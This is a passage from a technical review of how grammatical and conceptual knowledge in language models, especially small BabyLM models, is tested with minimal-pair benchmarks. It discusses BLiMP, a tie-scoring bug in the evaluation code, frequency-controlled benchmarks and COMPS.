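Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used GPT-2 and the open model Llama-3-70B for English, and a Chinese GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter Chinese Llama for Chinese.

The log-probabilities of the two sentences in a minimal pair should be correlated, because both depend on the same message, and the correlation should weaken as the pair becomes less well matched. Hu and colleagues used a separate model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured the match by the distance between the two lists. Both predictions largely held across models and languages. This is modest support, because two sentences that share all but one of their words will have similar probabilities under almost any model, including one that only counts words.

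A more demanding prediction is that, if the message cancels out, the difference in log-probability within a pair should track the difference in how acceptable people find the two sentences. The English test used 1,883 pairs from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, and the Chinese test used 213 pairs from a syntax textbook. Native speakers had rated each sentence separately on a seven-point scale. The sentences in some published pairs had little in common, such as one about apples falling to a lower deck and "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence", so Hu and colleagues dropped the quarter of pairs whose sentences differed most in spelling. In the remaining pairs, the differences in log-probability correlated with the differences in human ratings in both languages.

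The correlation should also have weakened for less well-matched pairs. It did in English, but there was no clear pattern in Chinese. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs covered a narrower range of distances, that the model measuring meaning may have been worse in Chinese, or that Chinese speakers' ratings reflect somewhat different factors. The small sample is another likely reason, because the 213 pairs were split into ten groups of about 21, and a correlation computed from so few pairs is unstable. The Chinese result does little damage to the theory, but only the English data support this part of it.

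### The missing threshold

The third prediction concerns a dispute that began when Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada prompted three OpenAI models to judge whether individual sentences were grammatical. The answers were almost at chance and changed when the question was repeated. Jennifer Hu and others re-evaluated the same models by comparing the probabilities of paired sentences, and reported that the results aligned closely with human judgements. In *Reply to Hu et al* (2024), Leivada, Günther and Dentella objected that this applies a different standard to models than to people.

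Their objection is serious because people can judge a sentence without seeing its ungrammatical counterpart, and a sentence either breaks a rule or does not. If probability reflects grammar, grammatical sentences should fall above some threshold and ungrammatical ones below it. The three linguists looked for the best possible threshold for two of the models. It classified 60 and 58 per cent of the sentences correctly, hardly better than the 59 and 56 per cent the models achieved when prompted. They then repeated the search on the 13 open models that Hu and Frank had tested, and the best thresholds reached between 55 and 61 per cent. They conclude that a model that needs the comparison to succeed already differs from a human speaker.

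They can accept the equation and still reject the step from a difference within a pair to knowledge of grammar. They attribute the difference to well-formed sentences being more common in the training data. Hu and colleagues could accept that explanation, since $\epsilon$ stands for the rarity of errors. Their test sets contain many implausible sentences that no one is likely to have written, so the models must have learned which patterns are common rather than which sentences are. The equation cannot show whether those patterns are rules of grammar or short sequences of words.

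Hu and colleagues have a strong reply about the threshold, because no threshold on raw probability can separate all grammatical strings from all ungrammatical ones. The probabilities of all strings add up to at most 1, so if an ungrammatical string has a probability of one in a billion, no more than a billion strings can be at least that probable. A language has infinitely many grammatical sentences, since their length has no limit, so all but a finite number of them must be less probable than the ungrammatical one. Even a perfect model of English would therefore fail Leivada and colleagues' test. Given the equation, we should also expect heavy overlap between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences of ordinary length, because the probabilities of messages vary so much. A grammatical sentence with an odd message can easily be less probable than an ungrammatical one with a commonplace message.

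This led to the prediction that probability may separate unpaired sentences poorly. Hu and colleagues pooled the English sentences and measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. They also tried scores that correct for influences other than grammar. One is the mean log-probability. Another is the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR), which compares each token's probability in context with its overall frequency:

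$$\text{SLOR}(s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})-\log p(t_i)\Big)$$

Suppose "He" has a log-probability of −3 at the start of a sentence and −5 in text overall, and "Cordelia" has −12 and −13. The raw scores differ by 9, but the corrected scores, 2 and 1, differ by only 1, so the name's rarity affects the comparison much less. Hu and colleagues showed that SLOR is the average pointwise mutual information between a token and the words before it, which relates it to the PMI score for multiple-choice answers. They estimated token frequencies from a million web documents because they had no access to the models' training text. Two further scores subtracted the string's log-probability under a simpler model, which picks tokens either at random or according to their frequency, and did not divide by length.

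The mean and SLOR did best, but no score had an AUC above 0.75. On minimal pairs, the same models chose the grammatical sentence about 80 per cent of the time. Both figures give the chance that a grammatical sentence beats an ungrammatical one, so for the best scores the advantage of matched pairs can be as small as five points. (The AUC tests also included sentences from outside the minimal-pair sets, so the comparison is rough.)

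The theory predicts that raw probability will separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly, but a model without any grammar would produce the same result, so poor separation is not evidence for or against a model's knowledge of grammar. The theory also doesn't explain how people judge single sentences, which they do without applying a threshold to raw probability. Hu and colleagues answer that a fair test has to suit whatever it is testing. That justifies testing models on pairs of sentences, but it doesn't justify calling the result human-like.

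### Probability and correctness

Katzir raises the more basic objection that people distinguish what is correct from what is probable, in language as in art, science and morals, whereas language models output only probabilities. In 2023 he asked ChatGPT whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word after "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday". It chose "are", which is common but ungrammatical here because the subject is the duck. Katzir concluded that the system did not distinguish likely from grammatical.

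The example itself is weak because it relies on a prompted answer and because "are" and "destroys" lead to different messages, as do "He" and "Cordelia". A fair test would compare "are" with "is".

The objection still holds without its example. Hu and colleagues' equation describes writers, who have messages and make errors. A language model learns only the left-hand side, the total probability of each string. Two models could give every string the same probability even if only one kept track of grammar separately from everything else. Katzir in effect denies that $g$ has any counterpart inside a language model. Hu and colleagues show that comparing the probabilities of a matched pair isolates grammar in the process that produced the text. They don't show that the model represents grammar separately, and no comparison of output probabilities could.

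Katzir accepts some uses of such comparisons. *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, by Lan, Chemla and Katzir, uses them to study whether children could learn English from the speech around them without innate knowledge of language. The paper treats a model as a stand-in for a better future learner. If the model's probabilities come close to the human pattern, the training text probably contains enough evidence to learn that pattern. If they don't, the text may not.

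Lan and colleagues tested questions and similar constructions, in which a word such as "who" must go with a gap later in the sentence. "I know who you talked with yesterday" is grammatical, but "I know who you talked with Mary yesterday" is not, because "Mary" fills the gap. Earlier work had found that models handle such simple cases. They tested harder ones, including sentences in which a gap in one half of a coordination requires a gap in the other. "I know who you met yesterday and will call tomorrow" follows this rule, and "I know who you met yesterday and will call Ed tomorrow" breaks it. Their seven models ranged from two trained on 8.6 million tokens of speech to children, about ten months of a child's input, to one trained on 402 billion tokens. They concluded that models trained on roughly as much text as a child hears do not even approximate the human pattern. Adding examples of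 the difficult constructions to the training text improved one model considerably, which suggests that a lack of such examples was part of the problem.

Answering Katzir directly requires looking inside the models. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, examined 25 of them, from 14 million to 14 billion parameters. When a model processes a sentence, it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Li and Kim averaged these lists over grammatical sentences, did the same for ungrammatical ones, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. They classified new sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical by where they fell along that direction. Unlike a minimal-pair test, this method needs only one sentence at a time.

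The method worked on kinds of error that Li and Kim had not used to find the direction. To check that the method was not simply detecting improbable strings, they found the direction again from the least probable grammatical sentences and the most probable ungrammatical ones. Katzir holds that a language model cannot tell these combinations apart from the usual ones. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model, so the direction reflects something other than string probability. Implausible content lowered accuracy by only about one point on average.

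This is the best evidence so far that something like $g$ exists inside language models, and it makes Katzir's strongest claim hard to maintain for the larger models. But even in the five models with the clearest signal, successful classifiers correctly classified only two thirds of English sentences, well short of human speakers. Finding information in a model's internal state does not show that the model uses it to predict words. Li and Kim also point out that pretraining text may include discussions of grammar, and even papers about BLiMP.

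### Models trained on little text

These results depend heavily on model size. Pythia-14M, the smallest model, gave a successful classifier on only 9 of BLiMP's 67 sets of pairs, while every other model succeeded on at least 27 and the best on 63. In small models, comparing probabilities within pairs was more sensitive than Li and Kim's direction, by up to 13.4 points when both had to pick the better sentence. In the largest models the difference shrank and sometimes reversed. The check that separated grammar from probability was also least convincing in the smallest models, so Katzir's objection still largely holds for them.

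All 25 models nevertheless learned from far more text than any BabyLM model, as did the models used to test the equation. Hu and colleagues limit their predictions to models that have learned a reasonably accurate distribution over strings, which they consider a fair assumption for moderately sized models trained on internet-scale text. Their smaller English model, GPT-2, has only 124 million parameters, but Lan and colleagues put its training text at 8 billion tokens, roughly 600 times what a model in the Strict-Small track learns from.

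The assumption matters because the message cancels out of the subtraction only if the model's estimation errors do too. The model's log-probability for a sentence is the true value plus an estimation error, so the difference within a pair contains both the effect of the grammatical error and the difference between the two estimation errors. The estimation errors mostly cancel for the words that the sentences share, but may not for the words that differ. If "moons" appears only three times in a model's 10 million words of training text, the model may estimate its probability poorly in any sentence, and so fail an agreement item regardless of what it has learned about agreement. The same kind of error can also favour the correct answer by chance.

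In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) tested language models, including some trained on speech to children, on example sentences from linguists' articles and a syntax textbook. The models' judgements were inconsistent with those of native speakers. Hu and colleagues reply that such sentence pairs are not tightly controlled, so differences in message may have hidden what the models had learned. The reply is reasonable, but researchers could use it to excuse almost any failure unless they decide in advance which pairs count as well matched. They could do this by measuring how far apart the two sentences are in meaning, though the Chinese results suggest this method is imperfect.

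Good results also need careful interpretation. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues respond to the argument that success by a model with little training text is more informative than failure, because a single success proves that the ability can be learned from so little text. They object that this holds only if the model could not have reached the right answers another way. The equation does not rule out other ways when the model's probabilities are poor estimates.

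BabyLM teams can at least test the assumption by using the code and data Hu and colleagues have published to check whether the probability differences their own models assign within pairs track human ratings as GPT-2's do. The minimal-pair argument would be better supported for a model that passed, while the BLiMP score of a model that failed might reflect something other than grammar.

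## Grammar tests and the cues that can solve them

BabyLM teams report their models' knowledge of English grammar mainly as a score on BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. The theoretical argument for minimal pairs holds only if the two sentences in a pair express nearly the same message and differ in grammar alone. How closely BLiMP's 67,000 pairs meet this condition depends on how they were made. Other researchers have since shown that simple rules can get many of the pairs right without using any grammar, and that the scoring code contained a bug.

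### Templates and human judges

Writing enough examples by hand would have taken too long, so Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, generated them by computer. They looked through syntax textbooks for recurring topics and wrote templates that fix the order of phrases in the good and bad sentence of each pair. A script then filled the slots from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. Labels on each item, such as "plural" or "takes an object", kept the script from putting words where they do not fit. Each contrast has its own set of 1,000 pairs, called a paradigm, and the 67 paradigms fall into 12 groups called phenomena.

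The script sometimes produced odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues consider this harmless because both sentences in a pair are equally odd.

Warstadt and colleagues checked the labels by having 20 native speakers choose the better sentence in each of five pairs from every paradigm, which gave 6,700 judgements. The majority agreed with the label on 96.4 per cent of the pairs. Individual speakers agreed 88.6 per cent of the time, which is the fairer comparison for a model, since a model also gives one answer per pair. They rejected two further paradigms on which the majority disagreed with the labels too often. But five of a paradigm's 1,000 pairs is a small sample, and it would miss a fault that affects only a few pairs.

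The table gives one unacceptable sentence for each phenomenon and four sets of scores, in per cent correct. The 5-gram model predicts each word from the four words before it, using counts from 3.1 billion tokens of text. The LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads one word at a time, was trained on a small amount of text, 83 million tokens of Wikipedia. The version of GPT-2 in the table has 774 million parameters. The last column gives the scores of individual people.

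| Phenomenon | Unacceptable sentence | 5-gram | LSTM | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | Many girls insulted herself. | 47.9 | 91.7 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Argument structure | Rose wasn't boasting Mark. | 71.9 | 73.2 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Binding | Carlos said that Lori helped himself. | 64.4 | 73.5 | 80.1 | 87.3 |
| Control and raising | There was unable to be a fish escaping. | 68.5 | 67.0 | 80.5 | 83.9 |
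| Determiner-noun agreement | Rachelle had bought that chairs. | 70.0 | 85.4 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Ellipsis | Anne's doctor cleans one book and Stacey cleans a few important. | 36.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 85.0 |
| Filler-gap | Brett knew that many waiters find. | 60.2 | 73.9 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Irregular forms | Aaron broken the unicycle. | 79.5 | 89.1 | 84.1 | 97.0 |
| Islands | Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2 | 46.6 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
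| Negative polarity items | The truck has ever tipped over. | 45.5 | 51.7 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew at most six guys. | 53.5 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | 60.3 | 80.1 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| All 67 paradigms | | 61.2 | 69.8 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

Filler-gap dependencies, which Lan and colleagues tested, link question words to gaps. An island is a part of a sentence that cannot contain such a gap if the question word is outside it. Negative polarity items are words like "ever" and "any", which usually need a negation or a question to be grammatical.

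A model can solve some pairs just by counting neighbouring words. It can prefer "Ron saw that man" to "Ron saw that men" because "that man" is a far more common sequence than "that men". Inserting an adjective between the two words, as in "that nice man", lowered the 5-gram model's accuracy by 35 points on average, but lowered the neural models' accuracy by only 3 to 5 points.

Other pairs are harder to solve from counts of neighbouring words. In "The sisters who met Cheryl bake", the noun next to the verb is singular, and "Cheryl bakes" is good English by itself, so the counts favour the wrong sentence, "The sisters who met Cheryl bakes". A reader has to recognise that "who met Cheryl" belongs to the subject and that the verb agrees with "sisters". The neural models still scored above chance on such pairs, but GPT-2 scored 22 points lower than on sentences with no distracting noun, and the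 LSTM 20 points lower.

### The BLiMP Supplement

BLiMP consists of isolated sentences, while much of the language children hear is conversation. For the first BabyLM challenge, in 2023, the organisers added five sets of pairs in the same format, known as the BLiMP Supplement. The sets cover four topics, illustrated here with invented examples.

- Hypernyms, or words for a more general category. A man who has a spaniel must have a dog, but a man who has a dog need not have a spaniel.
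- Agreement between question and answer. "The nurse" is a suitable answer to "Who left?", and "The ladder" is not. This topic has an easy set and a tricky one.
- Subject-auxiliary inversion, the movement of a verb such as "is" to the front of a question. "Is the boy who is tired asleep?" is correct, and "Is the boy who tired is asleep?" is not.
- Turn taking, where pronouns have to change with the speaker. The reply to "Are you coming?" is "Yes, I am", not "Yes, you are".

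The organisers balanced the items so that a fixed preference for certain words would cancel out, and designed the tricky answers to mislead. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), every model in the first edition scored close to chance on hypernyms, including the reference models trained on far more text. The organisers could not tell whether the models were guessing or had biases that the balancing cancelled out. Turn taking separated the models best, with some at chance while the leading entry passed 90 per cent and beat the reference models. The organisers suggest that the large share of transcribed dialogue in the BabyLM corpus may have helped. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) describes the same pattern a year later.

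The best models were nearly perfect in both years on subject-auxiliary inversion, a construction linguists have long used to argue that children must know something about sentence structure before they hear much language. But a near-perfect score is weak evidence that a model has learned the rule. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues point to a 2008 study by Kam and others, in which a model that counted only pairs of adjacent words chose the right sentence in template-made items of this kind. In the example above, "who is" is a common pair and "who tired" a rare one, which is enough to pick the correct question.

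### Elementary baselines

An average BLiMP score of 65 is well above chance but may be no better than the score of a model that only counts words. *A Comparison of Elementary Baselines for BabyLM* (Păpușoi and Nisioi, 2025) tests a range of systems with the 2024 BabyLM scoring code. The random system gives each sentence an arbitrary score. The word-frequency system adds up how common each word is in the training corpus, using either raw or logarithmic frequencies, and ignores word order. The n-gram models predict a word from the one to five words before it. The LSTM has 39 million parameters. GPT-BERT is a slightly altered version of the winning 2024 design, and some of its runs exceeded the current limit of ten passes over the corpus.

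The table gives scores in per cent for training on 10 million words. The ranges for the LSTM and GPT-BERT come from different tokenizers.

| System | BLiMP | BLiMP Supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.3 | 43.0 |
| Word frequency, raw | 65.4 | 64.2 |
| Word frequency, logarithmic | 66.3 | 66.1 |
| 2-gram | 62.7 | 58.9 |
| 5-gram | 63.4 | 60.3 |
| LSTM | 60.7 to 66.1 | 51.4 to 58.1 |
| GPT-BERT, BabyLM corpus | 78.7 to 79.6 | 58.8 to 63.3 |
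| GPT-BERT, mixed corpus | 79.1 to 80.3 | 69.2 to 71.5 |

The mixed corpus combines BabyLM text with educational web pages and computer-written textbooks. Its main benefit was on the Supplement.

Two of these results are suspicious. The random system scored 54.3, but with 67,000 pairs, luck alone would almost never move a random score more than half a point from 50. This suggests that something in the set-up favoured the correct sentences. Păpușoi and Nisioi call the random system a true floor and do not explain its score. The word-frequency result is stranger. That system cannot represent grammar, yet it beat every n-gram model and every LSTM, and on the Supplement it also beat GPT-BERT trained on the BabyLM corpus.

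### The tie fault

Păpușoi and Nisioi traced the high word-frequency score to how the code handled ties. In 22 of BLiMP's 67 paradigms, the good and bad sentences contain the same words in a different order, as in "Who will Elizabeth and Gregory cure?" and "Who will Elizabeth cure and Gregory?" A system that ignores word order gives both sentences the same score. The code counted ties as correct, so the word-frequency system got full marks on all 22 paradigms. When Păpușoi and Nisioi left out these paradigms, the average score of the logarithmic version fell from 0.663 to 0.498.

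The system scored 100 per cent on 22 paradigms and 49.8 per cent on the other 45, an average of 66.3, so ties account for its whole advantage over chance. Counting each tie as half a correct answer would have given about 49.9 on the full benchmark. Counting ties as correct probably inflated the system's score on the Supplement too, since moving "is" to another place in a question also leaves the words unchanged.

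Charpentier and colleagues rewrote the evaluation code from scratch for 2025, but the new code still counted ties as correct. To show how much this could inflate scores, Păpușoi and Nisioi built a dummy model that had learned nothing. It gave the observed next token a probability of 1 and every other token a probability of 0. Where the code left no token with a probability to score, the calculation produced an invalid number, which made both sentences' totals invalid. The code treated the two invalid totals as a tie, and the dummy model scored 100. A variant that avoided invalid numbers still scored 99.69.

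The fault probably makes little difference to ordinary entries, because a trained neural network rarely gives two different sentences exactly the same total. It matters for no-knowledge baselines, and it could give a model with broken output a perfect score on a leaderboard. Teams using the 2026 code can check for the fault in minutes by giving both sentences of every pair the same score. The result should be 50 if ties earn half a point, or 0 if they count as errors. Anything near 100 means the fault is still there.

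Once ties are dealt with, the 5-gram model's score of 63.4 is the most useful baseline for a model trained on 10 million words, because it shows how well a model can do with local word statistics alone. The official GPT-2 baseline in the 10-million-word track scores 65.2, only about two points more, although the scoring code has changed since 2024. GPT-BERT scores 79 or 80, and no simple system in the comparison comes close.

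### Rules that fit the templates

The templates also give all the pairs in a paradigm much the same structure, so a single trick may solve the whole set, as Vázquez Martínez and colleagues pointed out in 2023. They wrote a simple rule for each of the 67 paradigms, using only cues such as a word's position or ending. The rules scored 84.35 per cent on average and were perfect on 14 paradigms. For subject-verb agreement, it is enough to choose the verb that agrees with the first noun, which also solves the pair about Cheryl's friends. This rule doesn't identify the subject, so it would fail on a sentence such as "Near the houses, a dog barks".

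These rules show that grammar is not necessary for a high score, but not that language models use such rules, because the linguists who wrote them could see the templates and a model has to find any shortcut in ordinary text. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues do not claim that models use them, although they think it difficult to rule out. In speech to children, for instance, "himself" nearly always follows "he" and one possible male noun, so a learner could do well with a simple pattern.

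Vázquez Martínez and colleagues trained two 5-gram models, one counting words and the other parts of speech, on the same transcripts of speech to children as BabyBERTa, a small masked model from 2021 designed for such text. At least one of the two beat BabyBERTa on about a third of BLiMP's paradigms (21 in the paper's text, 23 in its summary table). Zorro, a similar benchmark with a simpler vocabulary suited to models like BabyBERTa, was even easier to solve with simple methods. Hand-written rules scored 94 per cent on it, and in one paradigm the correct sentence was always the one whose third-last word was "the".

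They recommended testing models on linguists' example sentences instead, where each sentence type comes in eight versions with different words. Human ratings varied by 0.29 standard deviations within a type and the neural models' ratings by 0.45 to 0.55, so the models' judgements depended more on the particular words than people's did. GPT-BERT's lead over the n-gram models shows that a small model can now do much better on BLiMP than BabyBERTa could, but it doesn't show whether that ability extends to unfamiliar words.

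### Words that a small model has hardly seen

Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025), in *LongTail-Swap*, counted how often BLiMP's words occur in the BabyLM corpora. They report that in about two thirds of pairs, the words that decide the pair appear at least 512 times in the 100-million-word corpus. A deciding word appears fewer than four times in less than 1% of pairs. A model can therefore earn a high BLiMP score without showing that it can handle rare words, which make up most of any vocabulary.

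LongTail-Swap, a benchmark by Algayres and colleagues, starts from the corpus a model has learned from. They sorted the corpus's nouns and verbs by frequency, from words seen once to words seen at least 512 times, and added inflected forms that never occur in it. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters wrote sentences for each word. The test swaps words between two sentences, so that "The strategist analyzes" and "The strategists analyze" become "The strategists analyzes" and "The strategist analyze". Algayres and colleagues had the same model tell the good sentences from the bad ones and discarded the items it got wrong.

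Using sets of four sentences removes word frequency as a cue, because a model that always favours the more common of the two words gets one of the two comparisons right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%. When Algayres and colleagues used single pairs instead, the link between word frequency and accuracy on agreement, which was strong with sets of four, disappeared in the 10-million-word test.

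The study covers eight model designs, each trained on 10 million and on 100 million words. The benchmark has three parts, which test meaning (where the swapped words are unrelated), the correct form of a word, and agreement. The table shows the models' average drop, in percentage points, from the most frequent words to the rarest.

| Part of the test | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
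| Meaning | 31.9 | 29.1 |
| Word form | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Agreement | 12.6 | 7.9 |
| Average | 20.8 | 16.3 |

Word frequency affected agreement least, and at 100 million words the relation was no longer statistically significant. This is probably because English marks agreement with endings such as "-s", which a model can learn from common words and apply to new ones. Experiments with tokenizers support this explanation. Models that read text one character at a time lost little accuracy on rare words in the grammatical parts of the test, but a great deal in the part on meaning.

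The designs also differed more on rare words. In the part on meaning, for models trained on 100 million words, the gap between the best and worst designs was 3.8 times as large on the rarest words as on the most frequent. GPT-BERT came first at both sizes, averaging just under 90 per cent, while the weakest design at each size averaged about 70. Two models with similar BLiMP scores may therefore differ considerably in how well they handle unfamiliar nouns.

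When one training sentence containing the tested word came before the test sentence, accuracy on meaning rose by about five points for the rarest words, but results on more common words and on grammar usually got worse. Models this small can apparently use some information from context, even though they do not learn tasks reliably from a prompt.

### Regenerating BLiMP with rarer words

A second benchmark, *FreqBLiMP* (September 2026), addressed the same question with BLiMP's own templates. White and Arase (2026) regenerated all 67 paradigms at three levels of word frequency, with 1,000 pairs per paradigm at each level. They expanded the vocabulary from dictionaries and other databases and changed only nouns, verbs and adjectives, leaving names and function words such as "the" as they were. The typical word at the rarest level occurs about seven times in 100 million words of general English,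 so it may not appear at all in a 10-million-word training set.

White and Arase tested seven base models, ranging from Google's small Gemma-4-E4B to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters. The average score fell only from 77.5 per cent with frequent words to 76.0 with the rarest. The table shows larger changes within this average, in per cent correct.

| Contrast | Frequent | Rare | Very rare |
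|---|---|---|---|
| Passive verbs ("was avoided by" against "was responded by") | 80.4 | 74.9 | 65.8 |
| Gender of "himself" and "herself" | 97.4 | 90.8 | 90.1 |
| Determiner-noun agreement | 92.5 | 93.4 | 93.2 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 83.4 | 87.2 | 85.8 |
| Filler-gap dependencies | 72.9 | 72.6 | 72.2 |
| Islands | 62.8 | 61.8 | 59.3 |

Models did worse when the answer depended on facts about a particular word, such as whether a verb can take an object. They did no worse on agreement, because word endings show number, and they improved on subject-verb agreement. White and Arase suggest that this is because common words mislead models more often. For example, in a sentence about a lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants, the familiar sequence "sergeants have" draws a model towards the wrong verb. When the nouns are rare, the wrong sequence is no longer familiar.

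Some of the decline is the fault of the sentences. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs. In the eight paradigms chosen because models had declined on them, the speakers could not decide on 15.6 per cent of the pairs with frequent words and 32.5 per cent of those with very rare ones, often because they did not know the words. White and Arase then kept only the pairs on which at least two of the three speakers supported the intended answer. The models' decline on these paradigms shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points but did not vanish. (For this comparison they scored the models by their answers to a yes/no question about each sentence.)

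The benchmark also provides evidence that large models do not merely remember word combinations. White and Arase looked up pairs of related words, such as a verb and its object, in a large corpus of American English. The corpus lacked 9.3 per cent of the pairs in the original BLiMP and 86.3 per cent of those at the benchmark's rarest level, yet average accuracy was only 3.7 points lower at the rarest level than on the original.

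This conclusion should not be extended to models trained on little text. FreqBLiMP tested no models trained on a BabyLM corpus, and LongTail-Swap found that small models lose 8 to 13 points on agreement with rare words, while the large models in FreqBLiMP lost none. The two benchmarks use different sentences, and the rarest words in LongTail-Swap appeared at most once in the small models' training data. The difference is still large enough to suggest that small models' accuracy on agreement depends more on how familiar the words are.

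### What small models can and cannot do

Agreement and word forms are the clearest successes. In Păpușoi and Nisioi's tests, GPT-BERT chose correctly between forms such as "this" and "these" before an irregular noun 98.6 per cent of the time, compared with 49.2 for the n-gram model and 78.1 for the LSTM. On past participles used as adjectives ("the worn jacket" against "the wore jacket"), GPT-BERT scored 99.6 and the n-gram model 62.2. Counts of short word sequences cannot explain these results, but they nearly explain agreement between a determiner and a regular noun, where the n-gram model scored 93.4 and GPT-BERT 97.8.

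A model can get a respectable average on filler-gap dependencies largely by preferring one common word. Some BLiMP paradigms contrast "Ann knew that Bob fixed the car" with "Ann knew what Bob fixed the car", where "that" is correct because nothing is missing. Others contrast "Ann knew what Bob fixed" with "Ann knew that Bob fixed", where "what" is correct because the object of "fixed" is missing, leaving a gap. A model that always prefers "that" would score 100 on the first kind and 0 on the second. Warstadt and colleagues' LSTM scored 97 on both paradigms without a gap, and 43 and 14 on the two with one. People scored between 75 and 97 on all four.

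Larger models trained on more text have the same problem. The large models in FreqBLiMP averaged about 96 on the two paradigms without a gap, but 25 and 14 on the two with one, even with frequent words. Models of this size have probably learned how "what" works. They probably fail because "that" is so much more common after verbs like "know" that this outweighs the evidence from the missing object, which comes only at the end of the sentence.

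Islands are the other persistent weakness. The LSTM scores 46.6 on them, which is below chance, and two of GPT-BERT's three worst paradigms test islands, with scores of 33.7 and 36.4. One of the two compares "David would cure what snake?" with "What would David cure snake?" Only the first is grammatical, as an echo question asked in surprise. But questions in text usually begin with the question word, so a model is likely to favour the ungrammatical sentence. On the other paradigm, individual people agreed with the intended answer only 61 per cent of the time, so it is a doubtful test of grammar.

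Warstadt and colleagues also trained their LSTM on different amounts of text, from 125,000 to 83 million tokens. Each doubling of the text added about six points on anaphor agreement but only 0.4 on islands. Extending the trend, they estimated that such models would need well over 10²⁰ tokens to reach human performance on the hardest phenomena. Their own GPT-2 result gives reason to doubt that estimate. GPT-2 was trained on about a hundred times as much text as the LSTM, which on this trend should have added two or three points on islands, but it scored 24 points higher. Its different design may explain part of the gain, but learning curves from small corpora are clearly a poor guide to what models can learn from larger ones.

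### Comparison with a 70-billion-parameter model and with people

Charpentier and colleagues found that some 2025 entries in the Strict and Interaction tracks, trained on at most 100 million words, did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In the Interaction track, a small model could learn from a larger model's feedback. Păpușoi and Nisioi's best GPT-BERT, trained on 10 million words, scored 80.3, and White and Arase report 80.1 for Llama-3.1-70B on the original BLiMP. The studies used different scoring code, so the exact order means little.

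Such a result is remarkable for so little text, but it reflects the benchmark at least as much as the model. Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 79.6, almost the same as the version nearly nine times its size, and the GPT-2 model that Warstadt and colleagues tested in 2019 had already scored 81.5. Scores have stayed close to 80 while models have improved greatly in other ways. Several paradigms evidently contain surface cues, such as the preference for "that", which push strong and weak models towards the same wrong answers.

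BLiMP scores understate how well large models can judge grammar. When White and Arase asked models whether each sentence was grammatically acceptable and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", Llama-3.1-70B rose from 75.3 to 82.7 per cent on their regenerated pairs, and Qwen2.5-72B rose from 76.6 to 85.9. One instruction-trained Gemma model rose from 58.9 to 88.3. Hu and Levy found the reverse with older models, which almost always did better when probabilities were measured directly. However, Gemma-4-E4B did little better than chance on the same question, and models trained on 100 million words are even less likely to answer it well. Two models with the same BLiMP score may therefore differ in their knowledge of grammar.

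Individual people scored 88.6 on BLiMP, about eight points above the best small models. The gap is widest on islands and on negative polarity items for models like the LSTM, and it has almost closed on agreement. People also make careless mistakes when they judge pairs for a small payment, and the majority of 20 judges was right 96.4 per cent of the time. The majority vote is a better measure of what speakers know than one person's answer on one pair, and against it the gap is closer to 16 points.

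Minimal-pair benchmarks now exist for many other languages. In *BabyBabelLM*, Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues (2025) trained small models in 45 languages. They tested the models on benchmarks for individual languages, including Basque, Chinese, Japanese, German and Turkish, and on MultiBLiMP, which covers the most languages. MultiBLiMP tests only subject-verb agreement, which small English models handle well, so a high score on it is not comparable with a high score on BLiMP.

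## Knowledge of concepts and its extension to new words

A model can learn that "geese" takes a plural verb without learning that geese have feathers. High grammar scores therefore don't show whether a small model has learned anything about the things words stand for. BabyLM tests this knowledge mainly with COMPS, a set of minimal pairs about everyday concepts. In 2025, BabyLM also included two tests on the forms of made-up words.

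### Properties, inheritance and association

Knowing a property means connecting it with the concepts that have it, such as yellow with bananas, and not with concepts that lack it. Inheritance passes a property from a category to its members. Someone told only that a dax is a kind of bird will expect a dax to have wings. Association, the tendency of two words to appear near each other, is a weaker link.

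Word association often gives the right answer, because people write about yellow bananas, but it can also mislead. Writers probably mention penguins and flying together mainly to say that penguins can't fly, so the two words may be closely associated even though the property is false.

Made-up words help separate these abilities. The method goes back to 1958, when the linguist Jean Berko tested whether children could form the plural of words such as "wug". If no training text contains "a dax has wings", a model can't recall the phrase and has to combine the sentence that introduces "dax" with what it has learned about birds.

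A model can still pass a test with a made-up word by association alone. In "A dax is a robin. Therefore, a dax can fly", a model that merely links "robin" with "fly" will give the conclusion a high probability. Ruling this out requires a second made-up word, so that the model has to track which name belongs to which animal.

### How COMPS works

*COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) starts from properties that 123 people listed for 638 everyday concepts. Such lists have gaps because people rarely mention the obvious. Participants listed "can breathe" for only 6 of 152 animals. *COMPS* uses a version with the gaps filled by hand, which covers 521 concepts and 3,645 properties.

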